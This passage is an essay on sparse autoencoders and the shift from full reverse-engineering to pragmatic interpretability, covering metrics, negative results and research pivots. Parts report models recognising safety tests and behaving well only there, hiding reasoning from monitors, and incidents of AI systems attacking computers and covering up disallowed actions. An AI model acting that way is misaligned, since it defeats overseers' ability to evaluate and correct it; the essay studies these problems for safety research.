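In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah was optimistic about dictionary learning. He wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability. After what he called very significant progress, he now saw five further hurdles to clear before understanding the network itself, and thought researchers could work on them in parallel.

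In the same update, Olah estimated that the model probably had at least a hundred times more features than Anthropic's largest SAE had found. That SAE had found 13 million, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But the model also had information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. He compared the rarest features to dark matter and warned that they might be impossible to find without a breakthrough.

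Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries simply add what smaller ones lack, which would make this problem less serious. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be split further). They then moved latents between SAEs of different sizes. Eight of the SAEs were trained on GPT-2 and had between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two were trained on Gemma 2 2B.

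When Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in a different form. The researchers could use these only to replace the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE, not as additions.

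The larger SAEs also combined properties that smaller ones represented separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A large SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but it then has no latent for blue alone.

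They looked for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on the directions of its 49,152 latents. The second SAE described each latent with about four entries from a dictionary of only 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts could pick that latent out of five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the second SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the original directions.

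Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a canonical dictionary and that researchers should choose a size that suits their task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't include SAEs as large as Anthropic's, but the incentive to combine features applies at any size.

### Random models and random latents

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018 by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and measured how well the descriptions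 predicted which tokens activated the latents.

In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained and random models were similar. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control that kept the trained model's weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared. A likely explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and even a random network preserves much of that structure. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word even in an untrained model.

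In trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded only that a good average description score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. An earlier version of the paper had a title about SAEs interpreting random transformers, and the current title emphasizes the metrics.

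Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could change those directions, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on the paper's summary scores.

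| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. But if an SAE this restricted scores almost as well as an ordinary one, the scores can't show that the ordinary one found the right directions.

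Korznikov's team also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true feature directions they knew. They combined 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one for each feature. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

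These data were built to satisfy the first four assumptions, so the failure is evidence against the fifth, though real activations may be easier or harder to separate than random directions. The result also makes it harder to choose between types of SAE, because TopK SAEs recovered known features best here but were the less consistent type in Paulo and Belrose's experiments on real models.

### The circle of weekdays

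The remaining tests concern whether features are one-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) called a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never present together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently, because two one-dimensional features would then describe a place equally well.

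*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the shape of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. Experiments that changed activations indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. An SAE represents each circle with several separate latents, so a researcher who labels the latents one by one could easily miss the circle.

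Olah responded in the July 2024 update that Anthropic's earlier definition of a linear representation "conflates two importantly different claims". The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors, and represents a stronger feature with a longer vector. He considered the second claim much more important and was willing to give up the first. He wrote that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if the second turned out to be false. He also acknowledged that the clarification was very overdue, because the team had promised in 2022 to publish an appendix on multidimensional features and never did.

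He suggested a way to tell a continuous circle from a collection of separate features. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of continuity. Engels's team had reported this kind of shift, with early times moving a weekday's representation towards the previous day and late times towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The time moved the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation along the circle towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Pushing it in a direction off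 the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

The researchers also moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed. The model's behaviour changed little near each of the seven days of the week and quickly between them. Activations for weekdays in ordinary web text clustered around those seven points, with none in between.

By Olah's test, the best-known multidimensional feature, the days of the week, looks more like seven separate states. This partly supports describing it with one latent per day. But a list of seven unconnected latents leaves out the fact that the states lie in calendar order in a shared plane, and the test result does not explain why they do. Other proposed shapes, such as a spiral for numbers, may pass the test that the days of the week failed.

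### Repairs and the assumptions they weaken

SAE researchers changed their tools while these tests were being published. The table lists six changes, and the last column gives the reasons, mostly as Barez and colleagues describe them.

| Change | How it works | Assumption it weakens | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE | One part decides whether a latent is active and another decides how strongly | The L1 penalty gives the right code | To prevent shrinkage |
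| TopK SAE | Keeps only the $k$ largest numbers in the code | The L1 penalty gives the right code | To set sparsity directly and avoid shrinkage |
| Matryoshka SAE | Trains small dictionaries inside larger ones, each of which must rebuild the activation alone | One list has the right level of detail | To organise latents at several levels |
| Transcoder | Predicts an MLP's output from its input | Rebuilding an activation reveals what the model computes | To describe a step of the calculation that a single-layer SAE cannot |
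| Crosscoder | Uses one set of latents for several layers | Each layer has its own separate list | To follow features that persist or change across layers |
| Error term | Adds back whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild | The latents add up to the activation | To keep the analysed model's behaviour unchanged |

Gated and TopK SAEs keep the original goal and change only how they reach sparsity. In Lakatos's terms, they are repairs to the protective belt. They fix shrinkage but keep the incentive for absorption, because a TopK SAE that uses one latent instead of two can activate another latent within its limit of k. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

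The other designs depart further from the original assumptions. A Matryoshka SAE makes its small inner dictionary useful by itself, so that dictionary is less likely to lose a general feature to more specific latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, observes that designs of this kind change the "candidate unit of analysis". A group of related latents may then be a better unit than any one of them. Transcoders take the model's calculation into account, which helps with a basic weakness of SAEs, that they can describe an activation well without matching how the rest of the model uses it. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that transcoders are better than SAEs for interpretability.

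Error terms are the clearest concession, and the easiest to overlook. With an error term $e$, the decomposition becomes

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + e.$$

This equation is always true, because $e$ is defined as the remainder. The loan team's second equation was similar, with a remainder that included everything activation size did not explain. The remainder here is substantial. The blogger agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that SAEs explain about 80 percent of the variation.

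Error terms let researchers study a circuit even though their dictionary is imperfect. Samuel Marks and his co-authors developed the approach for SAEs, and Anthropic used it in its circuit tracing. If the error term has little influence on a prediction, the latents probably cover the relevant information. If it has a lot of influence, the diagram at least shows where the explanation is incomplete. Reporting the error term is more honest than leaving it out, but readers have to check its size in every diagram to know how much the named latents explain.

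### Concessions in print

Researchers close to the method openly gave up parts of the assumption that SAEs find a model's true features, so this is not a case of quiet abandonment. Leask and colleagues titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Its co-authors include Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had co-written *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in 2023. According to agarriga, Nanda had done much to make SAEs popular, and Sharkey's group later gave up on them for theoretical reasons and began to decompose models' weights instead. Bart Bussmann co-wrote both the Leask paper and the one on Matryoshka SAEs, so at least one developer of the newer designs had already stated in print what was wrong with the older goal.

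Paulo and Belrose explicitly recommended treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues similarly advise the whole field to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. Google DeepMind's team announced in 2025 that it was giving SAEs lower priority.

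Anthropic's record is more mixed. Olah published one note correcting the definition of linearity and another on his doubts about rare features, without withdrawing the idea that a model has a true set of features for dictionaries to find. His comparison of rare features to dark matter depends on that idea, since features can only be hidden if they exist. He conceded that researchers may never find the whole set, but Leask's team went further and doubted that a single set exists.

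The old assumption also persists in the vocabulary. Leask and colleagues distinguish a latent, which belongs to the SAE, from a feature of the data. Many other papers call an SAE's entries "features", including several that present evidence that the entries change from one training run to the next. Kuhn described chemists who kept the word "compound" after changing what it applied to. A reader told that an SAE "found 13 million features" could reasonably take this as a count of things inside the model, although another training run could have produced a noticeably different set.

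### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs can be defended even if no list of features is correct. They need no labels, so they can bring up a property that nobody had considered, whereas a linear probe can find only a property that someone has already named and labelled. Barez and colleagues say SAEs were designed for this kind of exploration, and recommend probes and other supervised methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

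Engels and colleagues, for example, found the weekday circle with an automatic search through groups of SAE latents, and other researchers could then test it without an SAE. Gupta's team disputes what the circle means, but their experiments depended on someone having found it. agarriga also thinks researchers have overreacted against SAEs, since a good portion of what SAEs find is interpretable and the engineering could still improve. In the same post, agarriga discloses that SAEs had been no help in the blogger's own research on small recurrent networks.

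For exploration, a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis. Researchers can then check whether the hypothesised concept disappears from the model's behaviour when they switch the latent off, whether it appears when they switch it on, and whether anything unrelated changes. These checks matter because an SAE can produce sensible-looking latents even from a random network. A latent that passes them is useful whether or not another training run would have found it.

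Failing to find a latent is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a safety team searches an SAE for a latent that represents planning to deceive users and finds none. The model may lack that feature, but the feature may also be too rare for the dictionary, a more specific latent may have absorbed it, or an SAE trained from a different random seed might have found it. Training several SAEs would reduce the last risk but take more compute, and it would do little about the other two.

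## Complete understanding as the goal, and how success is measured

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so SAE researchers mostly judged a new dictionary by how accurately it rebuilt activations. This measure made sense under two linked assumptions. The first is that people can fully reverse-engineer a neural network, describing its parts and their interactions well enough to account for everything it does. The second is that a method gets closer to such a description when it rebuilds activations more accurately with the same number of active features.

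Researchers at Anthropic stated the goal of reverse-engineering in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, they compared their work to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They presented this as a hope, following the comparison with "If this were possible". They thought success might help explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. A partial description can explain a known failure without ruling out others in the parts it leaves out.

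The assumption about reconstruction shows mainly in how researchers compared SAEs. They plotted reconstruction error against the number of active latents and counted a lower curve as progress.

### What a reconstruction score leaves out

Researchers often test an SAE by putting its rebuilt activations back into the language model and measuring the loss. Let $L$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activations, and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the rebuilt activations. A common score is

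$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

Suppose these losses are 2.0 for the intact model, 12 with zeros and 2.3 with the SAE. The SAE then recovers 97 percent of the loss, but replacing activations with zeros nearly destroys a model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. The loss with the SAE is still 15 percent higher than the intact model's. If loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, that is the loss of a model trained with only about 6 percent of the compute.

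Bushnaq (2024) made this argument about real SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. He estimated that inserting one of the best available SAEs into a model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. His estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and covers one SAE at one layer. Studying a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which could degrade the predictions further.

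Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, replied that he largely agreed and called the usual scores misleadingly large. He proposed also judging SAEs on explanations, by whether researchers could state necessary and sufficient conditions for a latent to activate. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, agreed too, though he found the conversion to compute difficult in practice. He wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". The doubt was public in 2024, but in a comment thread that few people outside the field would have read.

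### Tests on outside tasks

Another way to judge a method is to test it on a task that can be scored without knowledge of interpretability. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe uses labelled examples to learn a weighted sum of an activation's numbers.

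The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, validated them on another 1,014 and tested them on 3,850. Some prompts disguised a harmful request, and others looked harmful but were innocent. The test prompts came from different datasets and used disguises that were absent from the training prompts. Most of the activations came from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a probe built from a few latents should pick up only the main concepts, while an ordinary probe could also learn accidental patterns in the training data. But ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe fitted the training data and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar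 ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, and these did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $e$ what the SAE missed, any weighted sum splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat h + w \cdot e.$$

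A probe that receives only $\hat h$ loses the information in $e$, which can matter a great deal even when $e$ is small. If harmful intent accounts for 1 percent of the variation in a model's activations, an SAE could reconstruct the other 99 percent and miss harmful intent completely. A good average reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE keeps the information a safety team needs.

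Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the result. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE may be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. Or the model may have a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. They also disclosed that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used the SAE probes to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, and removed these before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to detect the brackets.

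Two other teams reported similar results in early 2025, which matters because a single task could be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on difficult conditions where SAEs might be expected to help: little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. SAE probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the ordinary options brought no consistent improvement. The support is not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies.

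In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model to bring a given concept into its answer while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. A language model graded the concept, the instruction-following and the fluency. The benchmark combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a method that makes the model repeat "bridge" endlessly scores zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came next, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts, although the benchmark took many of its concepts from the labels of SAE latents. Those labels mostly describe what activates a latent, though, which may not be what the latent makes the model write.

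All of these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named. They are strong evidence against choosing SAEs as detectors or steering tools, but weak evidence against using them for exploration.

### DeepMind's two announcements

In the March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues said they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring mysterious failures, and advised other researchers to study the method's limitations instead of competing for better trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction. They wrote that current SAEs were clearly far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and that such a set might not exist.

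The team wrote that their own probing result was not enough to change their plans. They were concerned by the combination of several negative results and a shortage of positive ones. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where SAEs beat simpler methods should have been easier to find. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how hard people had looked and which tasks they had chosen, and the team acknowledged that nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best.

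The team announced this change at about the time it shifted its research. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and it described its next subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive, as plans. It said it would consider returning to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems, but did not specify how much progress would be enough.

Nine months later the team announced a larger change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that might directly help make advanced AI safe. They kept the skills and tools of mechanistic interpretability and left room for curiosity-driven research, but they said that their proposal was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that they did not much care what people called it.

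One reason Nanda and colleagues gave was that AI had changed quickly, creating new problems and opportunities. Another was that incomplete understanding had produced useful results, while anything near complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. Their main example came from Anthropic, which had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda used the same example in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

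That intervention needed only one useful direction, not a full account of the network. The gain is also easy to state, because the team partly repaired safety tests that had stopped working. The 8 percent is only an estimate of how the model would behave in real use, because subtracting a direction can also change other things.

The team recommended that researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task that tracks progress towards the real goal. Researchers should ask beforehand whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress, and choose another if it would not. Nanda and colleagues applied this standard to their own SAE work and found "significant tactical errors". They wrote that in the first six months or so after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in 2023, they had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. They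 had improved reconstruction scores without knowing what a lower but nonzero error meant. A perfect score would have been easy to interpret, but nobody expected one.

According to the post, the change had taken place "over the past year", so the team changed its practice before saying so publicly. It had already disclosed the part about SAEs in its March post. Because the team announced the change, it does not count as quiet abandonment, even though the fuller explanation came late. The team also did not fully reject the original assumption. It said that it could not rule out success for more ambitious projects with more time and money, and that it was not asking others to stop.

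### Anthropic's announcement

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that full understanding was no longer the main goal of Anthropic's team. The team now puts more weight on monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not write down, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises, but no longer expects every explanation to break a network into its smallest parts.

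Lindsey's reasons were existing problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only their output will miss more. There had also been a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

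Anthropic's team, like DeepMind's, changed its practice during the year before the announcement. In May 2026 it published its natural language autoencoders. In October it reported an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which it judged by how reliably the lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But it also continued its older work on SAEs, introducing a variant called the turn-averaged SAE in June and describing SAEs as a valuable tool.

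Readers of these publications could have guessed that the team's interests were shifting, but they learned only from the December statement that full understanding was no longer the main goal. Lindsey stopped treating complete understanding as a priority, but he did not give up the belief that it is possible. The difficulty he described may be one of time, cost or principle.

### The case for the ambitious goal

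Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after DeepMind's December 2025 post. He argued that understanding a mechanism helps most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that behaves well because it has good aims may look identical in tests to one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Gao drew an analogy to fixing a faulty program, where print statements reveal a little at a time but a debugger can reveal that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

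His other argument was that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working on future models. Knowing why gives researchers a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. This is a weakness of proxy tasks, because researchers can only score methods on the models and tasks they have now. The linear probes in DeepMind's study held up on unfamiliar disguises for harmful requests, but that is weak evidence that they would work on a later model that represents harm differently.

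Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), he and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights were zero, so each part connected to only a few others. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform a simple task by itself, and checked that the model failed without it. By this measure, progress means finding smaller circuits that pass both tests.

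One task was to close a string in Python code with the right quotation mark. An early layer uses one neuron to detect a quotation mark and another to record whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. People can follow every step of this circuit. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss.

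The drawback is that the sparse models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. The results support the hope of fully explaining how small networks perform narrow tasks when researchers have trained those networks to be understandable. But they do not show that a large commercial model could be explained the same way, since developers are unlikely to pay a hundred times more to train one.

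In October 2026, Cammarata revived the goal of complete understanding while rejecting reconstruction as a measure of progress. He separates research on a network's own neurons from research that extracts a list of features with "increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives" and usually ignores the original network. He expects much more from studying the neurons, and calls his retrained image classifier the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. But that feeling doesn't measure how well he understands it. A demanding test would be whether he can predict how the classifier will respond to unusual images, or how it will change if someone edits a particular weight.

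### When task scores crowd out understanding

DeepMind's detection study also shows a problem with choosing methods by their scores. The linear probe scored highest, but it does not explain how the model detects a harmful request or what the model does with that information. If a field rewards only the detection score, researchers have little reason to find out. They may also avoid questions whose practical value is hard to foresee, even though basic discoveries often begin with them.

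Nanda and colleagues tried to limit this danger by allowing time for exploration and by asking whether success on a task would be evidence about the larger goal. That helps only if researchers choose their tasks well. A safety team that needs a monitor can reasonably choose a probe without an explanation, but a team that wants to know whether a model's good behaviour will survive further training needs a task that can't be solved with a detector alone, such as predicting the effect of a change to the training data.

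Researchers can also test whether an explanation is true without putting it to practical use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had deliberately tested a huge number of spots without correcting for chance. Interpretability researchers face the same risk. If they test 10,000 meaningless latents at the usual 5 percent threshold, they should expect about 500 false discoveries.

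Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives, such as the possibility that the same pattern would appear in a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether the data can single out one explanation. If two explanations fit the data equally well, a better reconstruction score cannot show which is true. This standard is stricter than a reconstruction score and less tied to immediate usefulness than a proxy task, but researchers still have to think of the right alternatives.

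### Rebuilding an activation from a description

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder returns to reconstruction in a new form. Its two halves are the verbalizer, which writes the description, and the reconstructor, which works back from it. Anthropic defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. If $\hat h$ is now the reconstructor's output and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

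$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model reading the text would be thinking about. This produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Training for reconstruction then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

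A false description can still score well. Suppose the verbalizer writes "violin" whenever an activation represents doubt, and the reconstructor learns to turn "violin" back into doubt. The reconstruction would be excellent, but a reader would think the activation represented music. The team saw a milder version of this problem in early experiments without the preliminary summaries, when some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept improving. The summaries made the text readable, but they may also partly explain why it sounds like a plausible account of a model's thoughts. The paper acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

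To look for private codes like "violin", the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on particular words, but reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow as training continued. So the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. But the ordinary meaning of a false statement can also help reconstruction, so the researchers needed other tests to check whether the descriptions were true.

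They created five kinds of test in which they could predict what an activation should contain, and the descriptions did better on these tests as reconstruction improved. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 percent during training on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. The rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly the same, and the quality of the writing fell. Comparisons between models also give little reason to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of whether the descriptions are true. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had lower reconstruction scores than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

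False claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a specific record that the passage never mentioned. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true ones damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing a false claim on a related subject did more damage than removing an unrelated one. The reconstructor can still infer from the wrong record that the text is about Korean history, so a false detail can help reconstruction. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims were false.

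The team also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit could have produced this result just by making the word "mouse" more likely.

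A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a hint that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit concerned only the reward. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

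Most of these checks concern the input or simple behaviour, while auditors want to know what a model believes but does not say. The researchers therefore tested whether descriptions mentioned a suspicion of being evaluated when the model would be expected to have one. Such mentions appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate of such mentions was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed any suspicion in its own text. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and strengthening a direction associated with being tested raised it.

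These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not how often the model really suspects a test. On one evaluation, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model's own written responses, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. A verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain, which is much less likely with a linear probe.

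The assumption that good reconstruction means a true description has returned as a training objective, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the resulting descriptions as hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker, often before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts into English for training and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

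## Why retreats go unstated and what the silence costs the field

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team moved away from complete reverse-engineering. One reader thanked Neel Nanda for writing the post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The reader was almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, because the comment mentions leaving interpretability out of a 2021 paper on unsolved safety problems, and Hendrycks was that paper's lead author.

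The remark overstates how quiet interpretability researchers have been. They argued in print for years about gradients and attention weights, and some of the people who had promoted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped publish the evidence against them. But researchers were silent in smaller ways. For example, circuit research lacked a neuron baseline, Anthropic left an appendix on multidimensional features unpublished, and DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams took months to announce their changes of direction.

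### How often scientists keep doubts private

The best figures on private doubts come from psychology. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney posted a statement that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped report. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, in which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*) invited psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in the main result of one of their own papers. They accepted only cases where the researcher took responsibility for the error, and received 13 statements.

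They also ran an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, of whom 44 percent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. These respondents each described one case, and the loss of confidence was public in only 17 percent of cases. The others gave one or more reasons for not disclosing it.

| Reason for not disclosing the loss of confidence | Share of respondents (percent) |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about it | 68 |
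| The finding had attracted little attention | 46 |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33 |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25 |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25 |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24 |

The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, and warn that their sample is not representative. People with a doubtful finding may also have been more likely to answer. Losing confidence in one result is also different from giving up an assumption that a whole group shares. Still, 38 respondents, about 12 percent, had a case that met the project's criteria for a public statement. That is nearly three times the number of statements the project received from all of psychology.

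### No score that settles the argument

The most common reason in the survey was uncertainty, and interpretability researchers have more cause for it than most. If a new image classifier scores worse than an old one on a standard benchmark, its inventors can hardly claim that it is more accurate. An interpretability method can't be shown to be worse as clearly, because nobody has the correct explanations to score it against. No single result obliges the inventors of guided backpropagation to concede, since they could point to the redesigned tasks on which it passes the randomisation test, or to the experiments with blurred patches in which it beats plain gradients.

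Success is just as hard to recognise. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods, such as disabling parts and observing the effects, to a microprocessor whose design was fully known. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. Interpretability researchers can test their tools on networks with known answers, but they can't be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the algorithm they expected, and one forced to learn a particular algorithm may no longer resemble an ordinary network.

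Researchers who invent an interpretability method rarely concede that they were wrong because there is no ground truth to check its results against, but that doesn't explain why anyone would say nothing. In 2019, researchers argued more about attention weights because there was no decisive test for them.

### What a negative result earns

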